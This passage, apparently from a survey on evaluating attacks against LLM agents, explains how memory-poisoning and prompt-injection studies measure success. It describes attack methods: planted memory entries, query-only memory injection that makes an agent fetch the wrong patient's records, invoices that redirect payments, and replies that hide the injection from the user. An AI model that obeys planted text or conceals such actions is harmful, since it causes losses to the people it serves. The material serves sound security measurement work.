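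The researchers tested three agents running on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. They planted 20 entries among a driving agent's 23,000 stored experiences, 4 among a question-answering agent's 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and 2 among a hospital records agent's 700 past cases. According to the abstract, the poisoned share was below 0.1%. This is correct for the first two agents, but the hospital agent's share was nearly 0.3%. The hospital agent originally had only four cases, and the researchers added more because almost every attack they tried worked on the small set.

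On average, retrieval succeeded in 81.2% of tests, where success required every retrieved entry to be a planted one. After successful retrieval, the agent chose the target action, such as a sudden stop, 59.4% of the time. The final effect, such as a dangerous change in the car's path, occurred in 62.6% of tests. The abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval rate and is almost 20 points higher than the 62.6% end-to-end rate.

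The attacker also needs the poisoned store to go unnoticed. If planted entries turned up for ordinary requests, the agent would make mistakes and its operator might inspect the store. Researchers therefore report clean accuracy, the share of requests without the trigger that the agent handles correctly. Chen, Xiang and colleagues found an average loss of 0.74%. In one set-up, the question-answering agent's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 65.7%, while an older poisoning method lowered it to 55.6%. Accuracy rose by up to 3.3 points in four of the twelve set-ups, but this is probably noise, since the hospital tests used only 100 requests. Clean accuracy is also a poor measure of the effect of an entry aimed at a single supplier, because such an entry would hardly change an average over ordinary requests.

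AgentPoison's attacker must be able to add entries to the store, have the embedder's weights while searching for the phrase, and get the phrase into the victim's request. The requirement for weights is the easiest to relax, because phrases found on one embedder generally worked on others, including an OpenAI embedder available only as an online service. The need to get the phrase into the request is much harder to avoid. A clerk paying invoices, for example, has no reason to type it, and the attack is designed to do nothing without it.

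### Multiplying the stages

Suppose the harness retrieves a planted note about a supplier's bank details for 80% of payment requests. The agent then tries to pay the wrong account in 70% of those cases, and the bank lets 60% of those payments through. The overall rate is

$$P(\text{effect})=P(R)\,P(A\mid R)\,P(E\mid A,R)=0.8\times0.7\times0.6=0.336$$

where *R* is retrieval, *A* the action and *E* the effect. Out of 1,000 requests, 800 bring up the note, 560 lead to an attempted payment and 336 lose money.

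Any one of the three rates on its own would misrepresent the risk. The 80% includes 464 requests that did no harm. The 70% leaves out the 200 requests for which the note never appeared, and the 60% leaves out 440 requests. An attack that worked 95% of the time after retrieval would lead to the action in fewer than 5% of requests if the harness retrieved it for only 5% of them.

Multiplying the stage rates gives the end-to-end rate only if each rate is calculated on the runs that passed the previous stage and the final effect cannot happen any other way. AgentPoison's rates don't meet the second condition. With Llama 3 and one of the two retrieval methods, the question-answering agent had a retrieval rate of 66.7% and a target action rate of 21.7%. Their product is 14.5%, so the final effect should have occurred in at most 14.5% of runs, but the reported rate was 72.5%. For this agent, the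 final effect was any wrong or unhelpful answer, and the agent got 49% of questions wrong with nothing planted. Runs in which only some of the retrieved entries were planted may also have added to the total. Reports of an end-to-end rate should therefore include the same rate measured without an attack.

### Writing to memory as an ordinary user

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack that removes the need for direct access to the agent's memory store. It targets agents that save each request with the reasoning used to answer it, and reuse these records as examples for all users.

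The attacker logs in as an ordinary user and asks about patient A, adding a claim that A's data is now under patient B's number. The agent follows the claim, and the harness saves its reasoning to memory. The attacker then repeats the question several times, leaving out a little more of the claim each time. The agent keeps looking up B because it retrieves its own earlier answers as examples. Eventually the memory holds a normal-looking question about A paired with reasoning that fetches B's records. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent may show B's prescriptions.

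Across agents for hospital records, shopping and general questions, running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced the false reasoning. Later requests from victims produced it 76.8% of the time, with rates ranging from 57.0% on the MIMIC-III hospital database to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o. The memory stores started out empty or with four records. The attack also depends on users sharing a memory. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker has to take over the victim's account, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge.

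Legitimate records can weaken the attack, but the size of the effect varies between tests. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, the success rate on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but it was still 88.9% on a second hospital database and 97.8% for shopping. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that only six legitimate memories reduced the success rate from 62% to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to zero on Llama-3.1-8B.

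The difference probably depends more on what the legitimate records are about than on how many there are. The ordinary requests in Dong and colleagues' tests did not concern the victim, while two of Sunil and colleagues' six memories were correct answers about the patient under attack, so they competed with the planted records for retrieval. If this is right, a patient with a long history of correct queries would be fairly safe and a new patient would not. But Sunil and colleagues tested only one pair of patients, and their agent retrieved memories by similarity of spelling, not meaning.

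They found that success rose again, to 38% and 27%, when the agent retrieved ten memories instead of three. By then the store held six legitimate memories and four planted ones, so the agent was retrieving more or less everything. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit.

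### Planting memories from outside

GhostWriter assumes much weaker access than AgentPoison does, because the attacker only has to send an email or a calendar invitation and needs no login. Torres and colleagues filled five memory systems with a simulated work week of emails, meetings and changing deadlines, then ran 16 attack scenarios on four models. The systems stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and the reported activation rate, measured after retrieval, was about 60%. Many of the messages simply stated something false, such as a colleague's new email address, and contained no command. However, the simulated user always made the request that the attacker had prepared for.

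In Pulipaka and colleagues' study, the attacker controls only a document that the user opens. They report in their abstract that planted memories led to the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of tests, but this counts only tests in which the agent retrieved the memory. The success rate of the whole attack on related tasks with tools ranged from 3.0% to 66.0%, depending on the model.

Much of that range comes from the planting stage. When the assistant controlled its own memory, GPT-5.4 saved 97.0% of the false memories meant to cause harmful actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. Once a relevant memory was in the prompt, GPT-5.4 acted on it 83% of the time and Claude 60%. Multiplying Claude's rates for saving, retrieving and acting on these memories gives an overall attack success rate of about 4% (0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60). Measuring only the last stage would understate the difference between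 the two models.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested the stages separately because Claude produced only 15 successful plantings of this kind, too few to study what happened afterwards. For the later stages, they supplied every model with false memories. But on the public Claude website, 24 of 25 attacks planted their memory, although the researchers had picked attacks that had already succeeded.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested memory stores with a longer history. They joined AgentDojo tasks into sequences of 5 to 60 sessions and loaded the memory with about 48 harmless conversations before each sequence. They then put the attack in a single tool result in the first session. The table shows the results for five memory systems with an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna.

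| Memory system | Attack stored | Retrieved in later sessions | Acted on after retrieval | Acted on in all later sessions | Sequences with at least one harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.6% | 38.0% | 12.3% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 5.3% | 29.0% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 96.0% | 7.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 47.6% | 19.4% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 96.8% | 44.2% | 12.0% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

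For A-MEM, the 4.7% in the fifth column is 38.0% × 12.3%. This calculation omits the storage rate because the retrieval rate already includes sequences in which the system stored nothing. The storage rate is a poor guide to risk. Graphiti stored every attack but rarely returned one, because its search returns short facts about how things are related and leaves out the text of the original session. Letta retrieved the attack in 55.7% of later sessions when its memory started empty, and in 7.9% when the earlier conversations were loaded.

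### What counts as one trial

Memora's results can be summarized as 5.3% or 45.2%. The lower figure is useful for estimating how many payments will go wrong, and the higher one for estimating whether any will. The higher figure depends on the number of tasks in the test. If each task had an independent 5.3% chance of going wrong, at least one would go wrong in 42% of ten-task sequences and 93% of fifty-task sequences. Real tasks that share a memory are not independent, but a longer test still gives the attack more chances to succeed.

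The tester's choice of later requests matters just as much. A note about one supplier will look dangerous if every test request is a payment to that supplier, and harmless if the requests come from an ordinary week. The actual risk depends on how often the user pays the supplier, which a benchmark cannot measure.

The memory store also changes after an attacker plants an entry. In sequences that began with an empty memory, Yang and colleagues found that the attack affected fewer tasks over time in four of the five systems, while Letta's rate stayed around 15%. When an agent acts on a planted entry, the harness may save a record of the action, so a later failure can come from that record rather than the original entry.

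Material left over from one attack can also interfere with the next trial. When Dong and colleagues attacked a hospital store that an earlier attack had already poisoned, their success rate was 30%, compared with 50% on a clean store. Torres and colleagues avoided this by restoring the same saved memory before each scenario. Resetting makes trials comparable, but testers must still decide how long to wait for an effect. If they plant the note in March and end the test in May, they will record a failure even if the user pays the supplier in June.

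## What counts as a successful attack when the agent acts

Testers who plant text for an agent to read have to decide which response counts as a successful attack. The agent may comment on the text, start to follow it, or make the payment the attacker wants. Testers who choose different criteria will report different attack success rates from the same runs.

### Six possible criteria

The table lists six criteria from weakest to strongest and applies them to the planted invoice.

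| Criterion | What the tester looks for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent mentions the planted instruction | The assistant's reasoning or reply refers to the instruction | An assistant that warns the user also mentions it |
| The agent attempts a tool call | The assistant outputs any call after reading the invoice | It may only be opening the next email |
| The agent calls the right tool | The assistant calls the payment tool | Paying the genuine suppliers takes the same tool |
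| The agent uses the attacker's arguments | The call contains the outsider's account number and chosen amount | The bank may reject the payment |
| The environment changes | The money reaches the outsider's account | The bank may reverse the payment |
| The attack causes the intended harm | The user cannot get the money back | A simulated bank cannot show this |

An attack can succeed without passing through every stage. An agent can make the payment without mentioning the instruction, and a copied invoice with a changed account number contains no instruction. A tester looking for signs that the agent followed an instruction would miss the invoice attack, but checking the account number would detect the payment.

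In the invoice case, the tester can usually tell whether the attack succeeded by checking which account number was paid. Checking only for a call to the payment tool would report a successful attack in every run where the assistant behaved correctly, because an assistant that ignores the outsider still calls that tool to pay every genuine supplier. If the outsider is also a genuine supplier with a real bill in the inbox, the tester has to check the amount as well.

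*SecPO* (2026), which describes a way of training agents to resist prompt injection, includes tasks in which a correct run and a hijacked run involve the same kind of action and differ only in the target. In one, the user asks the agent to phone a customer, and the planted text redirects the call to someone else. The agent trained with the paper's method phoned the customer, while an agent running on Meta-SecAlign phoned the person the attacker chose. In another, the agent trained with the paper's method refunded one damaged item, while the Meta-SecAlign agent refunded ten orders belonging to other customers. In a medical task, the planted text changed only the diagnosis in the agent's answer, so no check on tool calls could have caught it.

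When the user's task needs no tools, a call to the tool the attacker named can be enough to count as a successful attack. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) built such a test, DirectInject, in *Render Before Reading*. The user asks for a summary of a document and answers to three questions about it, while text planted in the document asks for an unrelated tool call, such as a money transfer. Any working call to that tool counts as a success, whatever its arguments. An agent summarising a CV has no reason to transfer money, so the call is good evidence that it followed the planted text. But a transfer to the wrong account also counts, so the success rate measures how often agents follow the planted text and may overstate how often attackers get what they want.

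### Where studies draw the line

AgentDojo's main measure is the targeted attack success rate, the share of scenarios in which the agent achieves the attacker's specific goal. Debenedetti and colleagues also define an untargeted rate, which counts every scenario in which the agent either fails to complete the user's task correctly or causes harmful side effects. If an attacker's text is meant to redirect a payment but only confuses the agent into paying nobody, the attack counts as a success only under the untargeted measure.

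Under AgentDojo's strict check, an attack fails if the agent tries to pay the attacker but gets the account number wrong. This could have skewed the results of Zhang and colleagues, who were testing a defence that turns outside text into a picture before the model reads it. A picture might make digits harder to copy, and the defence would then get credit for an agent that obeyed the attacker but mistyped the number. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported a relaxed score, which also counts attempts at the harmful action with wrong or missing arguments.

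The choice of definition made little difference to most results. Across the 130 pairs of user task and attack goal, relaxed scoring raised the success rate by at most 5.4 percentage points for text and 6.2 for pictures. It changed nothing for six of the ten models reading text. GPT-5.4 mini reading pictures had the largest relative change, from 7.7% (10 pairs) to 12.3% (16 pairs). The defence still clearly helped that model under both definitions, since its rates on plain text were 29.2% with strict scoring and 32.3% with relaxed scoring.

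*T-MAP*, the evolutionary search for direct misuse, sorts runs into four levels. At the first level, the agent refuses and makes no tool call. At the second, it makes a call that fails with an error. At the third, called "weak success", it does part of the job but omits a critical step. At the fourth, it completes the harmful action through its tools. For the employee who wants the assistant to pay a company he secretly owns, the four outcomes might be a refusal, a payment call with an invalid account number, a draft that the assistant never sends, and a completed transfer.

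The level counted as success can change how two attack methods compare. In the web browser environment, averaged over three repeats, the ordinary evolutionary search avoided a refusal in 57.3% of its cells but completed the harm in only 1.6%, about one cell in 64. *T-MAP* avoided a refusal in 82.3% and completed the harm in 25.0%. *T-MAP* looks about 1.4 times as effective as the evolutionary search if any non-refusal counts as success, and about 16 times as effective if only completed harm counts.

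*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) gives agents partial credit. The benchmark has 110 basic misuse tasks, each requiring two to eight tools, usually in a particular sequence. In one, the agent is told to find a passport forger and order a passport by email. A program checks whether the agent called all the necessary tools in the right sequence and wrote to the correct address. A language model judges only whether the email requests a passport with the right personal details. The agent's score rises with the number of checks it passes.

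Partial credit records progress that a yes-or-no score would miss, but it makes an average harder to interpret. A score of 50% could mean that the agent completed half the tasks and refused the rest, or that it did half of every task and finished none. Andriushchenko and colleagues track refusals separately, checking every message because an agent may refuse after it has already made several calls. The tools in AgentHarm are imitations with no side effects, so its checks can examine the arguments passed to the tools but not changes to an environment. For this reason, the researchers treat the tasks as proxies for harm.

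In most of its scenarios, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena also required the agent's final reply to hide the attack from the user. A program checked whether the agent's tool calls or clicks matched the harmful action. A language model then scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the reply had to score above 7 on each. One criterion was always whether the reply concealed the injection and the harmful action. Dziemian and colleagues chose the threshold from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. They used both checks in 32 of the 41 scenarios, only the program in 7, and only the language model in 2.

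They judge the reply because an agent's log of actions is usually too long and complicated for a user to inspect. If the assistant reports that it has paid an unfamiliar account, the user may be able to phone the bank in time. If it says only that it has paid the bills, the user has no reason to look. The money has gone in both cases, but a scenario that checks both the action and the reply would count only the concealed payment. An arena success rate can therefore understate how often agents took the harmful action, and it is not directly comparable with AgentDojo's targeted rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates have flaws like this.

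### Starting an attack goal and completing it

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied both an early and a late criterion for attack success to the same runs. The agents browsed working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for storing and sharing code. The attacker could post only what an ordinary user could, such as a comment. The 21 attack goals included deleting the user's project and changing the email address on their account. Each goal was paired with two user tasks and two styles of attack, for 84 runs per agent.

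For the "intermediate" rate, GPT-4o judged from the agent's reasoning and actions whether the attack had diverted the agent from the user's task. For the "end-to-end" rate, a rule checked whether the final state of the website matched the attacker's goal. The table shows five of the set-ups, all with models that are now old.

| Agent | Diverted from the user's task | Completed the attack goal |
|---|---|---|
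| o1, standing instructions in the system message | 85.7% (72 runs) | 16.7% (14 runs) |
| o1, standing instructions in the developer message | 58.3% (49) | 15.5% (13) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.6% (45) | 3.6% (3) |
| GPT-4o-mini, calling browser actions as tools | 53.6% (45) | 0% (0) |
| GPT-4o, reading pages as text | 32.1% (27) | 1.2% (1) |

A change that reduces one rate may barely affect the other. Moving o1's standing instructions to the developer message prevented 23 diversions but only one completed attack. The two rates can also rank attacks differently. With the instructions in the system message, attacks hidden in a link diverted o1 in 41 of 42 runs and were completed in 4. Plain-text attacks diverted it less often, in 31 runs, but were completed in 10.

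Evtimov and colleagues labelled some of GPT-4o's actions by hand to see where attacks broke down. In nearly half the cases, the agent's first action after encountering the planted text served the attacker. After that, it sometimes returned to the user's task. It also often clicked on something irrelevant, even though its written reasoning still described the attacker's goal.

Later papers do not always distinguish between diverting an agent and completing an attack. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP for attack success rates of 16% to 86%. Those are the diversion rates, and the agents completed at most 17% of the attacks.

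### Whether an incompetent agent is secure

Evtimov and colleagues call this pattern "security through incompetence". They think the main obstacle to the attacks was that the agents could not finish what they had started, and urge researchers to develop attacks that keep control of an agent for longer.

An attack can arguably be counted as a failure when the agent tries to comply but lacks the skill. If an assistant tries to pay an attacker but cannot work the bank's website, the user loses nothing, and a company estimating its current losses has no reason to count that run. AgentHarm's scoring is close to this view. Earlier research had found that some jailbreaks make a model less capable, and Andriushchenko and colleagues consider an attack less worrying if it produces only incoherent actions. An agent that agrees to a harmful request but carries it out badly therefore gets a low harm score.

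This protection can disappear when the agent improves. Suppose an upgraded GPT-4o-mini were still diverted 53.6% of the time but could finish nine out of ten of the attack goals it started. The attack success rate would rise from zero to 48% with no change in the attack. The agent's incompetence also hurts the user. In the harness where no attack succeeded, GPT-4o-mini completed only 29.8% of the user's tasks under attack, compared with 75.0% in another harness, where 2.4% of the attacks succeeded.

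Incompetence may not explain the whole gap in WASP. With no attack present, o1 and GPT-4o completed similar shares of ordinary web tasks (21% and 19%), yet o1 completed 14 attacks and GPT-4o completed one. The attacks diverted o1 more often, but that explains only part of the difference. If every completed attack came from a diverted run, o1 finished 19% of the attack goals it started and GPT-4o finished 4%. The o1 harness also let the model see some of its earlier observations, while GPT-4o saw only the current page. An agent that returns to the user's task halfway through an attack may also be resisting the attack rather than failing to complete it.

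Caution can also produce a low success rate. Zhang and colleagues at first recorded no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 in AgentDojo. Inspecting the runs, they found that the model often put off financial actions when details were incomplete. They added a prompt stating that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. With this prompt, fixed templates still succeeded on only 1.5% of pairs, but a pool of attacks from automated searches and human experts succeeded on 97.6% of the banking pairs. The initial result was therefore weak evidence that Haiku could resist attacks when it did act.

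Asking the user before paying still protects them if they would notice a strange account number, but protects them much less if they approve whatever the assistant proposes. A test with no simulated user cannot distinguish these cases and will record a failed attack in both.

Agents' incompetence probably protects users less than it did in 2025. In the 2026 results from Zhang and colleagues, strict and relaxed scores were close, so agents that attempted the harmful call usually got its arguments right. The comparison with WASP is loose, because calling a function is easier than operating a website.

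Testers can report both rates. The rate of completed attacks matters more for someone estimating today's losses, and the diversion rate for someone about to install a more capable model. It also helps to know whether the agent could have achieved the attacker's goal. A tester can check this by having the user openly request a similar but legitimate action, such as a payment to a new supplier. AgentHarm includes a harmless version of each task for much the same purpose.

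### Programs and language models as judges

A program that inspects the bank's records gives the same answer every time, and planted text cannot influence how it judges them. But it detects only the outcomes its author anticipated. If it looks for a single payment of £5,000 to the outsider and the assistant sends two of £2,500, it will record a failed attack. It can also count harmless actions as successful attacks, as a check for any call to the payment tool would.

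A language model can check things that are hard to write rules for, such as whether a phishing email is convincing or whether a reply hides a payment. But Andriushchenko and colleagues avoid using one to grade an entire run, because such judges can be biased, poorly calibrated and open to attack themselves.

Some of a judge's apparent mistakes come from its instructions. In their tree search, Hofer and colleagues instructed the scoring model to count as a success any step towards the attacker's goal, a mere commitment to that goal, or a call to the first expected tool. These instructions make sense in a search, which depends on detecting progress, but they also help explain why many of the model's reported successes were false.

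The judge in *T-MAP* was too strict. People rated 96 runs, sampled evenly across the four levels, and the judge marked 29.8% of the runs they considered complete successes down to weak success. Other language models' ratings correlated more closely with the judge's (0.89 to 0.97) than people's ratings did (0.83), so agreement between models is not enough to show that a judge is accurate.

### How judging errors change the measured rate

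The effect of judging errors depends on how often attacks really succeed. Let *a* be the true attack success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes make up a share *a* of all runs, and the judge counts TPR × *a* of them. Failures make up the remaining 1 − *a*, and the judge adds FPR × (1 − *a*) by mistake. The expected measured rate *m* is the sum:

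$$m=\mathrm{TPR}\times a+\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-a)$$

Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge catches 90% of successes but also counts 5% of failures as successes. In 10,000 runs, the judge counts 90 of the 100 real successes and 495 of the 9,900 failures. The measured success rate is therefore 585 in 10,000, or 5.85%, which is nearly six times the true rate, and about 85% of the reported successes are false.

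This judge would also hide most of the benefit of a good defence. If the defence halved the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate would fall only from 5.85% to about 5.4%. As real successes become rarer, false positives make up a larger share of the reported ones. This probably helps explain why the successes reported by Hofer and colleagues' scoring model were less often real on GPT-5 than on the less resistant Qwen3-4B.

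At high success rates, missed successes distort the measured rate more than failures counted as successes. The judge in the example overstates any true rate below one in three and understates any above it. The human ratings for *T-MAP* imply that its judge detected at most about 70% of complete successes. If it never counted a failure as a complete success, the reported average of 57.8% would correspond to a true rate of about 82%.

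A tester who knows both error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

$$a=\frac{m-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

When successes are rare, this correction requires a very accurate estimate of the false positive rate. Suppose the tester assumes a false positive rate of 5%, but the judge counts 4% of failures as successes. With a true success rate of 1%, the measured rate would be 4.86%, and the corrected rate would be an impossible −0.16%, approximately. The tester would have to label about 1,800 failed attacks by hand to estimate a false positive rate near 5% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

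The judge's error rates may also vary between agents. An agent that quotes planted instructions to warn the user might cause more false positives than one that silently ignores them. The judge could then rate the agent that gives warnings as less secure, even if neither carried out an attack.

It is often easier to have a person check only the runs that the judge marked as successful. In the example, that means reading 585 runs instead of 10,000 and discarding 495. The measured success rate would then be 0.9%, slightly below the true rate of 1%, because the judge missed ten successes. Finding those ten would take much longer, since they are scattered among the 9,415 runs that the judge marked as failures.

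## Turning attempts into a success rate

Once testers know which runs succeeded, the success rate they calculate can still vary several-fold depending on what they divide by and how many tries they give the attacker.

### What a success rate estimates

An attack success rate (ASR) is an estimate, just as the survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for a wider population of future patients. Two papers can both report an ASR but estimate different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that red-teamers often compare such rates, which is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

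Four choices determine what an attack success rate (ASR) measures. Testers choose the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows about the system. They choose a distribution of goals, meaning which harmful outcomes the attacker wants and how often each one comes up. They also choose a criterion for success and a rule for combining several attempts at the same goal. Testers can use two ASRs to tell which system is safer only if these choices produce quantities worth comparing and each test measures its quantity accurately.

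Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported 89% success for Generation Exploitation and 31% for gradient search (GCG) on the same chatbot. Generation Exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. It drew 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising one, while gradient search got a single response. If each response had a 1% chance of success, 392 of them would include at least one success about 98% of the time. A fairer test would also try 392 of the 500 versions of the attack that gradient search produces for each request.

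When they repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all settings. More randomness helped mainly because it gave many requests a small chance of success, which added up over repeated attempts. They also sent 160 plain requests to one of the models 50 times each, with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, although it used a different judge.

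Poorly chosen goals can also make an ASR misleading. Ten of those 160 requests were meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering one of them would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were debatable.

These cases all involve chatbots, but the same four choices apply to agents. An agent test also needs a user task, an environment and a place for the attacker's text. The assistant may be more likely to pay a planted invoice when the user asks it to pay the bills than when the user asks it to list them. Testers therefore have to explain how they chose the user tasks as well as the attack goals. The harness and the agent's permissions are part of the conditions, because the same model may be safer if the bank asks for approval.

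Let *x* be a scenario drawn from a distribution *D*, and let *s*(*x*, *k*) be 1 if the attacker's *k*th try achieves the goal and 0 otherwise. If one success in *K* tries is enough, the quantity is

$$A_K=P_{x\sim D}\Big[\max_{1\le k\le K}s(x,k)=1\Big]$$

A tester can count a scenario as broken if any of the attacks tried on it succeeds, or can report the success rate of the best single attack across all scenarios. If two attack templates each break a different tenth of the scenarios, the best single template has a success rate of 10%, but an attacker who can try both will break 20%.

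A success rate also depends on whether the testers developed the attack on the scenarios they report. Hofer and colleagues developed one general attack on tasks from AgentDojo's office, Slack and banking environments, then tested it on GPT-5. The attack worked about as well on new combinations of tasks from those environments, but it never worked in the travel environment, which they had not used to develop it. Its overall success rate of 4.7% therefore depends on how much of the test took place in the environments used for development.

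### Choosing the denominator

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, participants held 271,588 chats, each a single try, and made 67,634 submissions, each a request to have an attack judged. The 8,648 successful attacks amount to 3.2% of chats and 12.8% of submissions. Because participants mostly submitted attacks that seemed to work, the 12.8% partly measures how well they could recognise their own successes.

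Dziemian and colleagues use the rate over chats, which better reflects the work an attacker has to do. This rate counts every unsubmitted chat as a failure, although no judge checked those chats. A participant who missed a success or didn't submit it would lower the rate slightly.

A third way to calculate the success rate is to divide the number of scenarios broken by the total number of scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro then looks about three times as vulnerable as Claude Opus 4.5 (37 scenarios broken against 13), compared with 17 times when the rate is calculated per chat. The scenario rate shows what share of scenarios a determined crowd could break, but it rises with the number of attempts, and Gemini received more attempts.

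Three models also faced only 29 of the 37 scenarios, skipping all the computer-use ones, because they could not read images. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time in computer use and 8.9% with ordinary tools, so its overall rate reflects a weakness that the contest could not test in those three models.

Agents can also produce output that is hard to score as a success or a failure. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) classifies an output as invalid if it breaks the required format, repeats the user's tool call or contains nothing of substance. The paper reports one success rate over all outputs and another over valid outputs only. The table shows both rates for the plain version of the attack on four agents, all running on models that are now old.

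| Agent's model | Valid outputs | Success rate over valid outputs | Success rate over all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 24.1% | 87.4% | 21.1% |
| Llama2-70B | 45.1% | 86.9% | 39.2% |
| Llama2-13B | 1.7% | 50.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4 | 98.8% | 23.6% | 23.3% |

Qwen-7B looks nearly four times as vulnerable as GPT-4 when only valid outputs are counted, but slightly safer when all outputs are counted. Llama2-13B's 50% success rate comes from about 9 successes in 18 valid outputs, too few to judge the agent reliably.

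Zhan and colleagues prefer to compute the success rate from valid outputs only, because they regard an invalid output as a sign of incompetence rather than resistance. This is reasonable for predicting what would happen if the format errors went away. But the attack may have caused many of the errors, since without one, all of Llama2-13B's outputs and 82.4% of Qwen-7B's were valid. An agent that stops working when it reads a planted invoice avoids paying the attacker but also fails to pay the user's bills, and the rate over valid outputs excludes that run.

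Testers can also count only the runs in which the agent reached the planted text. Every run in InjecAgent and the arena qualifies, because their tests start with the text already in the agent's input. Suppose the assistant opens the planted invoice in 60 of 100 runs and pays it in 12. The attack success rate is 12% over all runs and 20% over the runs in which the assistant opened the invoice.

The 20% rate helps testers study how the model treats hostile text, but it can mislead them when they compare agents. A less competent assistant might reach the invoice only in the easiest scenarios, so its rate would cover only those. As with poisoned memories, a rate for a later step can also hide how rarely an attack gets that far. In Zhan and colleagues' data theft tests, an agent running on a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned for tool use collected data in only 5.7% of its valid runs, but it sent the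 data to the attacker in 100% of those cases.

### Repeated tries

Suppose each try has a chance *p* of success and the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *K* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one success})=1-(1-p)^K$$

With *p* at 1%, 90 tries give the attacker about a 60% chance, even though no single try has become more effective.

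The formula applies to one scenario, or to many scenarios that all have the same *p*. Real scenarios differ, and a one-try average does not show by how much. One agent might have a 10% chance of failing on each try in every scenario, while another always fails in a tenth of scenarios and never in the rest. The attack success rate on one try is 10% for both. After 25 tries per scenario, the attacker will have succeeded in about 93% of scenarios against the first agent, but still only 10% against the second.

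Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model what happens between these extremes. They assume that the success chances across harmful requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. For large *K*, the share of requests broken at least once is then approximately

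$$A_K\approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}K^{-a}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to other numbers. The share still unbroken shrinks in proportion to *K*^−*a*, so *a* sets the speed. A small *a* means that many requests have almost no chance of success. If *a* is 0.4, making ten times as many tries leaves about 40% of the unbroken requests still unbroken.

The table shows the two extreme cases and an agent whose risk follows such a curve, with *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 3.6. All three agents fail 10% of the time on a single try.

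| Tries per scenario | Same risk in every scenario | Risk varies between scenarios | Always fails in a tenth, never elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 31% | 10% |
| 25 | 93% | 58% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 75% | 10% |

For a given average single-try success rate, repeated tries help the attacker most when every scenario carries the same risk. Applying the simple formula to an average ASR therefore usually overstates how much repeated tries help.

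The number of tries can also change which attack looks stronger. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that making small random changes to the text did worse than a more sophisticated method on one try but overtook it by the fifteenth. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error under two percentage points. However, they tested chatbots, not agents, and the fitted curve describes only the requests, attack, model and judge they used.

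Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many attempts each was allowed. On one chatbot, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat a story-writing template by 32 percentage points when the rewriting attack could produce up to 25 responses and the template got one. When both could produce up to five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

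Hofer and colleagues provide some evidence that risk is uneven across scenarios for agents too. Against GPT-5, their tree search had almost the same average success rate whether it wrote a separate attack for each pair of user task and attack goal (4.5%) or one general attack for many pairs (4.7%). But the separate attacks succeeded at least once on about 14% of the pairs, and the general attacks on 30%. Dividing each average by the matching share of pairs suggests that, on the pairs where they ever succeeded, the separate attacks worked about 32% of the time and the general attacks about 16%.

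In January 2025, CAISI repeatedly attacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over 25 attempts at each attack, the average success rate across five attack goals rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success in every scenario, 25 attempts would almost certainly have produced a success, so some scenarios must have been far harder than the average suggests.

Repeating a test adds information only if the results can differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, points out that this requires either the attack or the target to vary. If the tester sends the same text 25 times to a model that always picks its most likely next word, the 25 tries give no more information than one. The study recommends checking for variation by dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of tries. In its main experiments, this ratio was between 0.97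 and 1.00.

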